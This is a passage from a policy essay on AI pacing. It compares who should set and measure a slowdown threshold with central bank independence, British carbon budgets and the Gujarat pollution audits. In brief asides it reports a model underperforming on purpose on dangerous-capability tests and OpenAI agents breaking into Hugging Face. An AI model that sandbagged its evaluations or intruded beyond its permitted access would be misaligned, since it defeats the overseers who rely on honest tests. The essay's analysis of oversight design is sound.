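Türkiye's President Erdoğan went much further. According to EconoFact's *The Erosion of Central Bank Independence* (2025), he issued a decree in 2018 that removed the central bank governor's five-year term from the law, then dismissed three governors between 2019 and 2021. Inflation averaged 14 percent in 2017–2018 and 63 percent in 2022–2023. Many countries had high inflation after the pandemic, but very few had rates that high.

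Türkiye's central bank had ranked well above New Zealand's for legal independence. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more independence in 1995, shortly before hyperinflation began. EconoFact also reports that across 150 countries from 2000 to 2023, those with more effective governments had lower inflation, after allowing for differences in the law.

Debelle still believes that independence contributed to the low inflation of the 1990s and 2000s, but concedes that this judgment "mostly relies on assertion, rather than empirical proof", especially for advanced economies. China's entry into the world economy also held prices down in those years, and many countries adopted inflation targets at about the same time. Independence probably lowered inflation somewhat in countries whose governments respected it. There is much less evidence that it did so by making promises credible, and most of that evidence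 comes from financial markets.

### Testing the conditions against AI

Delegation to central banks worked best under conditions that the operator of an AI brake may not have. Nobody has run comparable studies on AI, so the comparison below relies on judgment.

#### An agreed and published measure

The public can look up consumer price inflation and see within months that a central bank has missed its target, but there is no comparable measure of the danger from AI.

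Financial stability, which many central banks also have to protect, is a closer match for AI safety than inflation is. Debelle observes that everyone can agree the financial system was unstable in 2008. It is much harder to agree beforehand on what makes it stable, or on whether a central bank should raise interest rates to restrain a boom. Debelle doubts that independence contributed to the crisis, but independence did not prevent it. For AI, people could agree beforehand on a capability threshold, but they do not yet agree on what would make AI safe.

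#### Reversible errors

A central bank can quickly reverse a rate rise, although its mistakes can still do a lot of damage. Germany's disinflation from 1981 to 1986 reduced output by a total of about 21 percent of a year's GDP, but the economy recovered.

Mistakes about AI are less evenly balanced than mistakes about monetary policy. Braking too early delays useful products and may permanently give up a lead over a rival. Braking too late could allow harm that nobody can undo. These risks are evenly balanced only for short, early slowdowns that do not let a rival take a lasting lead. The central bank studies mostly use inflation averaged over a decade or more, so a bank with one terrible year in forty could still look successful. This makes them a poor guide to a body whose main purpose is to prevent a single event.

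#### Repeated decisions

A central bank builds its reputation through dozens of public decisions within a few years. The operator of an AI brake can't do the same if it rarely orders a slowdown. The law could give it smaller decisions to make, such as certifying each new model or ordering a two-week delay before an unusually large training run. Companies and foreign governments could then see whether the operator follows its own rules and whether inspectors catch violations. But a good record on two-week delays would not show that the operator could stop the whole industry for six months against a president's wishes. Central banks face something like their hardest test fairly often, whenever a recession comes before an election.

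#### A supporting constituency

Pacing has supporters inside the AI companies, as the July 2026 letter showed, and they know the subject at least as well as bankers know inflation. But the operator would have to stop these same companies, and the supporters may withdraw their support the first time an order is expensive for their employers.

Posen found that inflation was higher in industrial countries where the central bank also supervised the banks, which fits the idea that an industry is less eager to defend an institution that regulates it. The operator of an AI brake can't avoid this problem, because its whole job is to restrict AI companies.

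Organisations that suffer from AI accidents but don't sell frontier models would be more reliable defenders, possibly including insurers, hospitals and banks that fear cyberattacks. Many of them also want better AI, so it is unclear whether they would fight for a slowdown that delayed it. Those who would lose from a slowdown, such as chipmakers, are easier to identify. For now the operator would have knowledgeable supporters but few it could count on.

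#### A government that respects the law

The central bank reforms that Acemoglu and colleagues studied made the most difference where constraints on politicians were moderate. But a country that generally constrains its government well can still give it wide discretion over AI. In 2026, US officials made Anthropic suspend two models without needing a new AI law. An executive with that much discretion might also find ways around an operator. A law creating the operator would therefore be most likely to work where courts or legislators would object if the government ignored it.

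### Which findings carry over to AI

The findings about how independence fails carry over best to AI, because they depend on how governments behave, not on anything specific to monetary policy. The operator of an AI brake could have an excellent charter and still give way to private pressure from the government, as the Federal Reserve did under Burns. Anyone judging the operator's independence should look at how often its heads leave early and why. Few early departures would not prove independence, since a compliant head may also stay for years.

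The finding about lending limits probably applies to AI, though less strongly. A ban on financing the government is easier to check than a general promise not to interfere, and an AI law could similarly forbid the government to exempt a favoured developer, or its own military projects, from a slowdown order. But central bank lending directly causes inflation, whereas exemptions may be a smaller part of the AI problem. Government spending also rose after central bank reforms, and a government that can't cancel an AI slowdown might likewise subsidise whatever kinds of development the order leaves free.

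The British bond market's response in 1997 mainly helps predict how investors would react. People who finance data centres might change their plans as soon as a credible operator exists, much as bond traders did. Rival governments have more to lose by trusting the operator too early, and they can't assume that its first order will stand.

The most famous finding, that independence lowers inflation without reducing growth, does not apply to an AI slowdown. It describes average results from institutions that have a published measure and make frequent decisions. A slowdown is also meant to delay progress, so it has a downside that independence seemed not to have. Supporters of a slowdown have to show that the reduction in risk is worth the delay, and studies of central banks can't show that.

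## Deciding who sets the goal and the threshold

Somebody has to decide how much danger is worth accepting for faster progress. In the running example, the legislature tolerated a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of a war-scale AI accident and set the threshold at 80 of 100 research tasks. Companies will argue mostly about the threshold, because reaching it can force them to stop.

### Two decisions in one number

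Suppose the legislature's advisers estimate that the yearly chance of such an accident is one in 100,000 when the best model completes 60 tasks, one in 10,000 at 80 tasks and one in 1,000 at 90. These are technical estimates, which may be badly wrong but can be corrected with evidence. How large a chance to accept is a value judgement that testing a model cannot settle.

A legislator who wants to raise the threshold to 90 may believe that the advisers exaggerate the risk, or may be willing to accept ten times as much risk. Nobody can tell which unless the law states the tolerated risk separately from the threshold. A company that could never persuade the legislature to accept ten times the risk might get the same result by persuading a technical committee to change its estimates.

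Even a careful law can't separate the two decisions completely. If half the advisers think 80 tasks already means a risk of one in 1,000, someone must decide whose estimate to use. Using the middle estimate is less cautious than using the highest, so choosing between them is also partly a choice about how much risk to run, and the legislature should make it.

### Goal, target and instrument

Debelle and Fischer distinguished only between goals and instruments, but Lybek (2004), in *Central Bank Autonomy, Accountability, and Governance*, describes four categories of central bank autonomy. A bank with goal autonomy can choose its main objective from several in the law, as the US Federal Reserve can when employment and price stability conflict. A bank with target autonomy has one main objective set by law and chooses the numerical target for it, as the European Central Bank does for price stability.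 A bank with instrument autonomy pursues a numerical target that the government sets in agreement with the bank, as in New Zealand. The last category, limited autonomy, covers banks that are almost government agencies.

A law that told an AI operator only to prevent catastrophes, and let it choose the threshold, would give it target autonomy. The European Central Bank has similar freedom. It first defined price stability as inflation below 2 percent, then changed this to below but close to 2 percent in 2003 and to 2 percent in 2021. No elected body had to vote on either change.

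An AI operator with target autonomy would have even more freedom than a central bank with it. An inflation target directly measures what people care about, whereas a score of 80 tasks is only a sign of danger. The operator would therefore choose both how much risk to tolerate and which measure to use as a proxy for it. The tolerated risk is part of the goal, but the measure is closer to an instrument because it is useful only for keeping risk within that limit.

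### Which decisions suit officials

Economists have also asked more generally which decisions politicians should hand over to officials. Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, model a policymaker whose results depend on ability and effort. Others see the results but can't tell how much of each went into them. An official wants to look able to professional peers and future employers, so every improvement in results helps. A politician wants to be re-elected and has no reason to do better than re-election requires.

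The difference matters most in difficult jobs, where people are unsure how able the policymaker is. Good results are then strong evidence of ability, so the official works harder, while the politician works less because re-election depends less on effort and more on luck. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that technical tasks that require unusual ability should go to officials. Poor monitoring weakens the effort of both, so it is not a reason to prefer either.

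Their answer is less clear when the task is to divide benefits. A politician who needs two votes out of three can split everything between two voters and leave the third with nothing. An official does better if voters can instruct the official to be fair and trust the official to comply. If the official would divide benefits arbitrarily, cautious voters prefer the politician, who at least has to please a majority. In India, a commission of independent officials that shares out federal revenue has kept closer to its fairness criteria than a similar commission of politicians. But politicians like to keep such tasks because handing out benefits helps them win elections.

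*Bureaucrats or politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2008), a sequel about policymakers with several tasks, adds criteria. Politicians are better when nobody is sure what society wants and flexibility is valuable, when policies interact, or when losers need compensation. Officials are better when time inconsistency or short-term thinking is a problem, or when vested interests have a lot at stake.

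By these criteria, officials should translate the tolerated risk into a measurable threshold, because the work is difficult, few people can do it well, and companies stand to gain a great deal from a lenient threshold. However, the model relies on officials doing good work to impress future employers, which is doubtful here because many of an AI expert's likely employers are the companies that the threshold might stop.

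The criteria conflict on who should decide how much risk to tolerate. Politicians seem better suited because nobody knows exactly how much risk the public would accept, and because a slowdown would affect defence and trade and create losers, such as patients waiting for a new drug and workers building data centres. But companies will lobby hard, and the temptation to break the promise to slow down may be strongest when the threshold is reached. Those are reasons to let officials decide.

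On balance, the decision should stay with politicians, because a legislature can deal with the temptation in another way, by fixing the tolerated risk well before any model nears the threshold and the temptation becomes strong. Lobbying should also be weaker at that point, since companies don't yet know which of them the threshold will stop first. However, deciding early doesn't help officials learn what the public would accept.

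### Five kinds of threshold

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) says that supporters and opponents of pacing argue past each other because nobody has said how it would work. Leicht distinguishes three types of pacing: input limits, which reduce the resources that go into AI development; safety gates, which make developers meet a standard before they continue; and speed limits, which allow only so much progress in a given time. He wants to prepare all three and combine them in sequence. A threshold for any of them needs a unit, and the main candidates are training compute, share of compute, capability scores, speed of progress and assessed risk.

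**Training compute** is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The EU's AI Act already uses it to determine which general-purpose models are subject to extra duties. A company can work out before a training run whether the run will exceed the limit, but somebody has to decide what counts. The essay *Keep the Future Human* would include the computing used to adapt a finished model and to prepare the data for that step. For a small model trained on a larger model's output, it would also include the computing used to train the larger model. A limit on training compute becomes less strict as developers learn to do more with the same computing power, even if nobody changes it.

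A cap on **share of compute** limits how much of its computing power a company may use to make better models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and have independent auditors check the figures. They estimate that a 15 percent cap on work that improves capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their illustration, a company cuts that work from 64 percent of its computing power to about 20 percent.

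Larsen and Dean admit it is hard to say exactly which work improves capabilities. They count anything that has some positive effect, including safety research that also makes models more useful. A percentage cap has another weakness, because a company that doubles its computing power under a 15 percent cap may also double the amount it uses to build better models. Leicht thinks input limits in general are fairly easy to game.

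**Capability scores** are a more direct measure of danger because they measure what a model can do. The running example uses one. But a company could train a model to do badly on the relevant tests. A score also doesn't account for safeguards, so a careful company would have to stop at the same point as a careless one.

**Speed of progress** can mean a cap on how fast scores rise, but most current proposals use waiting periods. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a legislature set a minimum wait before a company uses a new model internally for anything but safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Amodei's proposed speed limit for the law is 60 to 90 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), while other proposals for similar delays run to six or nine months. These figures differ too much to come from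 a settled technical method.

**Assessed risk** is measured in the same unit as the goal. Experts estimate how likely each company is to cause a catastrophe, and a company whose estimated risk is too high must change what it is doing. This gives companies credit for safeguards as well as for slowing down, but the estimates depend heavily on judgement.

### Four options from August 2026

Soon after the open letter of July 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposed four ways to slow American companies. Three of them use quantities that auditors could check, and the fourth uses assessed risk.

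| Option | Limit | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers | Companies could prepare training data for later |
| Minimum shares | 70 percent for outside customers, 25 percent for safety research whose results are public | Gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak |
| Older models only | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must decide what counts as helping with research |
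| Risk cap | Less than a 1 percent existential risk per month | Depends on the assessors' judgement |

The share of computing power for safety research would start at about 5 percent and rise to 25 percent. Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code, so a company that used this computing power to improve its models would be helping its competitors. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to decide which research is really about safety.

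The limit on older models would slow development most if AI could otherwise improve itself very quickly. People who doubt this will happen might accept the limit because they would expect it to have little effect. Legislators who disagree about the danger could therefore still agree on this threshold.

The AI Futures Project considers a well-run risk cap the best of the four. A company could lower its assessed risk by using safer methods, even ones ten times less efficient, and could move faster when it had good evidence of safety. The project also lists serious drawbacks. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A compute limit is harder to abuse in this way because it applies equally to everyone.

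Three months later, on the project's own blog, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues against requiring companies to convince outside auditors that a model is safe, a policy closely related to the risk cap. Westover says nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so companies might carry on as before with an official stamp of approval. Approving models individually would also ignore the possibility that someone steals a company's methods. Westover compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake only near the edge.

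For now, Westover prefers blunter limits, such as a six-month delay before companies use new models for AI research. Another possibility is capping computing for that research at 10 percent of what companies spend at the end of 2026. Unlike a limit set as a share of a company's computing, this cap would not grow with the company. Westover and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about timing, because the project also recommends starting with the simpler options while assessors develop their methods.

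Experts are therefore the right people to compare these units, but the choice also affects which companies lose most. Reserving a minimum share of computing power for outside customers favours a company with many customers and weak research. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta helped popularise the idea of moving computing power from research to customers, and that cynics think Meta is better at deploying products than at making breakthroughs. Alesina and Tabellini's warning about dividing benefits applies here, so officials should recommend a unit and publish who would gain from it, and the legislature should vote on it.

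### What 1 percent a month means

The AI Futures Project defines the catastrophe behind its risk cap as the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and possibly extinction. A limit of 1 percent a month may sound strict for something so bad. But a company that runs a 1 percent risk every month has a 0.99 chance of avoiding catastrophe each time, and

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.114

so its risk over a year is about 11 percent.

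The project's calculation assumes three frontier companies, and the cap seems to apply to each of them separately. If their risks are independent, the combined risk is 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30 percent a year. A law that required "less than 1 percent a month" could therefore mean 11 percent or 30 percent a year, depending on whether it covered the whole industry or each company, a choice that a drafter might easily treat as a detail.

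Total risk also depends on how long the slowdown lasts. With three companies at the cap, it reaches about 42 percent after 18 months and about 60 percent after 30. Slower development could therefore increase total risk if companies used their full allowance every month. A limit on total risk over several years would prevent this.

To stay within the running example's combined limit of one chance in 10,000 a year, three companies would each have to keep their monthly risk below about one in 360,000. The AI Futures Project itself points out that the US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A risk of 1 percent a month is roughly 14,000 times that hourly rate, and the outcome would be much worse.

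The project chose 1 percent because it thought the United States might achieve it without losing its lead over China. As an example, it assumed that full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of AI takeover, and that safety rules could reduce this to around 40 percent while keeping the country ahead. It would relax the cap if China accelerated and tighten it if China regulated. This is a reasonable way to find out what is feasible, but it assumes that keeping the lead is worth some of the remaining 40 percent risk. Some people would rather lose the lead, and others would consider the estimate absurdly high. Technicians can work out what each choice implies, but they have no special authority to choose for everybody else.

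### Britain's carbon budgets

Britain has tried letting experts recommend emissions limits while politicians adopt them. The Climate Change Act 2008 committed the country to cutting greenhouse gas emissions to 80 percent below their 1990 level by 2050. The Act also requires carbon budgets, which limit total emissions over five years, and governments now set each one about twelve years before it starts. The independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level, a minister proposes a budget, and Parliament votes on it. A minister who departs from the recommendation must publish the reasons.

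The arrangement has reliably produced targets. Parliament set the first six budgets in line with the Committee's advice, under governments of both main parties. In May 2019 the Committee recommended a stricter goal of net zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament adopted it the next month. The country met its first three budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022, and by 2024 its emissions were roughly half their 1990 level.

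It has been less successful at making governments act on the numbers. In 2024 the Committee found credible plans for only a third of the cuts needed to meet the country's 2030 target. The High Court ruled the government's climate plans unlawful in 2022 and again in 2024. Meeting the early budgets is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the financial crisis and the pandemic reduced emissions independently of climate policy.

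Britain's carbon budgets count emissions within the country but not those from making the goods it imports, so closing a factory and importing its products looks like progress. The first five budgets also left out international flights and shipping. An AI threshold that covered only training inside one country would similarly give companies a reason to train their models abroad.

Parliament may also have had little control over the target. The House of Commons approved net zero after about 90 minutes of debate and without a formal vote, although the Committee expected it to cost 1 to 2 percent of GDP a year by 2050. When a committee proposes a single figure and the legislature approves it with little scrutiny, the committee has in effect set the goal. An AI committee could avoid this by giving the legislature three levels of risk to choose from, each with its estimated delay.

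Agreement on the goal did not last either. Almost every member of Parliament supported the original Act, but in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it. Adoption by Parliament gave the target legitimacy and made it awkward to abandon, but did not protect it from political challenge, and would not protect an AI threshold either.

### Changing a threshold

Any threshold for AI will need changes, probably often, because companies will find new ways to train models and tests will become too easy. The challenge is to allow honest corrections without letting people move the limit whenever it starts to matter, as xAI did when it dropped its draft thresholds.

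Whoever revises the threshold should state publicly whether the revision changes the tolerated risk or only the estimate of how the measure relates to that risk. If new evidence shows that 80 tasks means a danger of one in 1,000, officials should lower the threshold to keep to the legislature's goal, and they need no new vote to do so. If the government wants a higher threshold because a rival is catching up, the evidence about the model may not have changed. That revision changes the goal, so the legislature should vote on it.

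Fixed review dates make it harder to call a review just when a company wants one, but the tolerated risk and the measure need different timetables. Lybek argues that a target set by the government will not fully reassure people unless it holds for a long period, so the legislature might review the tolerated risk every four or five years. Leicht warns that passing a bill may take longer than a generation of models, and that a lot could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. Officials would therefore need the power to revise the measure every month or two, while keeping to the level of risk the legislature has set.

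Britain's Climate Change Act has a useful test for revisions between fixed dates. A minister may change a carbon budget only if the circumstances behind the original decision have changed significantly, and must first get the Climate Change Committee's advice. When the government reviewed its fourth budget in 2014, the Committee found no such change and the budget stayed as it was. But the Act has a loophole that lets a government loosen the next budget by carrying unused emissions forward. In 2024 the Committee advised against doing this with the surplus from the third budget.

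An AI law also needs a rule against loosening the threshold when a model is close to it. The law could let officials tighten the threshold at once but delay any loosening, perhaps by a year. This would be safer than freezing the threshold once any model completes 70 tasks, because a model might jump from 65 tasks to 83 between two tests, and the freeze would then never apply.

A year's wait could keep a mistaken threshold in force and stop useful work for no reason. Replacing leaked tasks under rules published before the test need not wait, because it corrects the measurement. In an emergency, annawang would let an auditor release one named model early to deal with a specific incident, without changing the threshold. The legislature would then confirm or revoke the decision. If the threshold is plainly wrong and the delay does serious harm, the legislature can still change the law, but it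 will have to do so openly.

### The case for letting experts set the goal

Some people would let experts choose the tolerated risk as well. Lybek gives one argument for this in monetary policy. If the main reason for delegating to central bankers is that they are better informed, they should set the target or even the goal, as well as choose the instruments. Specialists also know much more about AI than legislators do, and a figure like one in 10,000 may mean little to someone who has never had to estimate such a risk.

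Specialists could also adapt faster. Westover writes that the ideal would be a competent team that decided at every moment how much AI research to allow, and which kinds. Alesina and Tabellini found that politicians prefer to keep some decisions that voters would be better off having officials make, so politicians are not reliable judges of when to delegate.

Experts' better information is a good reason to let them advise, but it doesn't determine how to weigh an earlier cure against a small chance of disaster. Lybek recommends target autonomy only if people accept that price stability is the best contribution monetary policy can make to growth. With that agreement, the European Central Bank could choose between slightly different versions of low inflation. There is no such agreement about AI. A cap of 1 percent a month for a single company allows over a thousand times the yearly risk in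 the running example, and sensible people might defend either level of risk.

Even experts disagree about when to start. In August 2026 the members of the AI Futures Project all favoured aggressive pacing once AI could fully automate software engineering. Some thought starting at once was clearly good, while others thought it was neutral or only weakly good. They differed partly because they expected that milestone at different times, and a vote among them would have settled the matter only for the group. Westover concedes that people couldn't agree on the ideal team or legislate for it.

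A body of experts would also tend to choose a goal that suits its own position. It might ignore lost progress, as Walsh's result about central bankers suggests, or give progress too much weight if its members came mainly from AI companies. In both cases, the public would have no obvious way to correct the body short of abolishing it.

The experts' supporters are right that politicians may refuse to choose any goal, as happened in the United States in September 2026. A law could let the expert committee's recommendation take effect if the legislature has not voted on it within, say, 60 days. Legislators could still reject or replace the figure, but they could no longer block a slowdown by doing nothing. They would have to pass that law first, so it would be most useful in a country that wants a threshold but can't agree on a number.

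## Deciding who measures whether the threshold has been reached

In the running example, evaluators counted 83 completed tasks out of 100, and the company wanted to discard six of them because they had leaked into the training data. The company had an obvious interest in the lower count. The evaluators may also have had interests, depending on who hired them and who might hire them next. The legislature's care in choosing a threshold of 80 matters little if the people who certify the score have a reason to find 79.

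Testers could have a reason to report that the threshold has not been reached, whether they answer to a company or a government. A company that chooses its own tester can replace it after a bad result, so the tester wants to please the company. A tester that answers to a government faces similar pressure if the government does not want to order a slowdown.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on the first problem comes from environmental audits of factories in Gujarat, India. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years running, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report.

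Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) explain in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest one at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently never took the samples. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely read them.

Working with that regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

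- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lot.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

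Under the old rules, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below that limit. The new rules cut such false reports by 80 percent. Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Honest measurement changed what plants did because the regulator penalized violations, and the dirtiest plants had the most to fear because it reserved its harshest penalties for large ones.

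The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that each needs the others. Without remeasurement, a well-paid auditor could still take a bribe. Without assignment by lot, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency, and an auditor assigned by lot but paid the old fee could not afford to do the work. A country that copied only the easiest part for AI might therefore gain little. About 30 percent of plants filed no audit in a given year, and the new rules did not clearly change that, so even a very good tester needs someone to make companies submit to testing.

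Credit ratings suggest that rich countries have the same problem. Rating agencies usually charge the issuer, the company whose debt they grade. Duflo and colleagues cite a study comparing the grades that two agencies gave the same companies. One agency charged issuers and the other charged investors, and their grades differed more when the first had more business at stake. In another study they cite, one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its ratings team, which was under commercial pressure. The gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades, so the agency had the expertise to see the risk. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to charge in advance, which made it harder for issuers to pay only for grades they liked, but issuers still chose the agency.

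### Governments that forecast their own budgets

Budget forecasts illustrate the second kind of dependence. A government that has promised to limit its deficit often writes the forecast used to judge whether it will succeed. In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), the economist Jeffrey Frankel compared the official forecasts of 33 countries with what happened. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, especially in booms and at a horizon of three years. The bias was larger in euro-area countries, whose treaty rules capped deficits at 3 percent of GDP. In later work with Jesse Schreger, Frankel found that the bias was worst when a government was already over the cap. Such governments tended to forecast a rapid improvement that did not happen, which let them appear to comply with the rule.

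Chile avoided this. From 2000, panels of independent experts estimated the long-run price of copper and the trend of GDP, which largely determine its budget target. Its forecasts were not too optimistic even in booms, and it saved during the boom of 2002 to 2007. Frankel and Schreger also found less bias in euro-area countries where an independent fiscal institution supplied the forecasts. Countries that create such bodies, usually called fiscal councils, may simply care more about sound budgets, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial. A government can also act without its council. In September 2022, British ministers announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility. An independent measurer therefore needs the right to report without being invited.

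An operator that ran its own AI tests could bias the results in either direction. If the threshold were 80, an operator that feared a fight with the president might report 79, while a cautious official of the kind Rogoff recommended might be tempted to report 81. Having someone else run the tests therefore protects companies as well as the public.

### Who pays the tester

In September 2026, Amodei promised embedded evaluators with employee-like access to Anthropic. They would check that the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank supervisor works for the state, and the bank can't choose a different one.

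Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator within a week: Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic pays Accenture, and that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic is right, because the company being evaluated now pays its evaluator, which was also the basic flaw in the old Gujarat audits, however honest the people involved.

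METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, avoids part of the problem because it is funded by donations, but the companies still give it model access and free usage. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. This power is the more serious problem, because a better funding arrangement would not remove it.

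In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy propose separating three jobs, both structurally and financially. They would allow no industry money for specifications, which define what counts as "safe" and "tested". Companies could fund infrastructure, the shared testing tools for every evaluator to use, through an engineering body such as MLCommons. The third job is evaluation, the testing itself.

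The running example shows why it helps to separate these jobs. A company gains little influence over the score by paying for the secure computers on which a test runs. But if it pays for the specifications, it might get a lenient rule on leaked tasks before anyone runs the test, and could then safely accept any evaluator. The jobs still overlap somewhat, since whoever builds the tools also decides what is easy to measure.

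Public money removes the dependence on companies but may create dependence on the government. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. For comparison, Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year. The Center is part of the Commerce Department, so it answers to a president who rejected a slowdown in September. A levy on frontier developers, fixed by law for several years and paid into a common fund, would be safer than a fee from the company or a yearly government grant. The Gujarat trial doesn't show who would pay for such a fund permanently, because the researchers raised the money themselves.

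### Who picks the tester

The choice of tester matters even if every tester is honest. Suppose the threshold is a score of 80 percent, and a model can complete 83 percent of all relevant tasks. On a fresh set of 100 such tasks, it will score below 80 about 17 percent of the time by chance. A company that can commission three separate tests and submit the lowest score has about a 44 percent chance of showing a result below the threshold. Assigning the tester by lot would remove this advantage, provided the company could not commission further tests and submit one of those instead.

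A lottery needs several qualified evaluators to draw from, and there are few. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) listed METR, Accenture and SecureBio as Anthropic's evaluators. Anthropic was also in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine, which is a sensible minimum, but it still selects its own evaluators.

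The companies' worries about secrecy could shrink the pool of evaluators further. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) describes talks about barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks less likely, but it would tie each evaluator to a single client. A public body could offset that by guaranteeing the evaluator's income and moving the evaluator to another company after a fixed term. Fixed terms alone would not be enough, since Gujarat limited how long a firm could audit one plant and still got false reports.

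### What access the tester has

In 2026, outside testers depend on AI companies for access to models. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that companies grant this access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. A tester in that position can describe only the models it received, so it can't certify that no model has crossed a threshold.

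Until recently, outsiders also tended to start testing late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model shortly before release could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model can do damage inside the company long before customers see it, and the danger also depends on whether the company monitors everything it runs. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The break-in still supports its argument, since the model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI used only internally.

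For a threshold like 80 of 100 tasks, the measurer would need a complete list of models in training or internal use, the right to test any of them at short notice, and a way to check the list against the company's computing records. Employee-like access comes closer to this than any earlier arrangement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR's team of six received company equipment and workspace in October. But six people can't follow every training run, and their access depends on Anthropic's promise. In November, Amodei included both testing and embedded evaluators among his principles for legislation, which would make such access a legal requirement.

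Deep access has its own dangers. Nguyen and his co-authors warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Daily contact may also weaken an evaluator's judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who believe that auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors became more truthful when their incentives changed, but they spent only about three days a year at each plant rather than working there daily.

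### Who may publish the result

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But in negotiations in early October, both companies still wanted strict control over publication, according to a Reuters report summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, although it reviews and signs off reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It usually cuts confidential details, and evaluators may disclose when the cuts are large.

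METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how such terms work in practice. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

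Anthropic's reason deserves some weight, especially from supporters of a slowdown, because a detailed account of how one company speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same. But one of Reuters' sources noted that a company's most valuable secrets are often the facts outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

Certifying whether a threshold has been reached should reveal fewer company secrets than publishing a full risk assessment. The public needs to know the score, how the evaluators obtained it and how uncertain it is, and the evaluators can report all of this without revealing how the company trained the model. The law could give evaluators an absolute right to publish the verdict and to send the full evidence to the operator. The company could request cuts only to the public version of the evidence, and a third party, perhaps a judge with technical advisers, would decide whether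 to allow them. Evaluators should release the verdict to the public and the operator at the same time, so that neither the company nor the government has time to dispute it privately before it is published.

### Who checks the checker

In Gujarat, engineering colleges remeasured auditors' readings and could never audit the same class of plant themselves. AI capability tests could be checked in a similar way. The company would preserve the exact model, and a second team would run it on fresh tasks without knowing the first team's score. If the differences were large or repeated, the first team would lose money and eventually its licence. A body like the one that oversees American auditors could administer the penalties. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a private non-profit corporation decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them.

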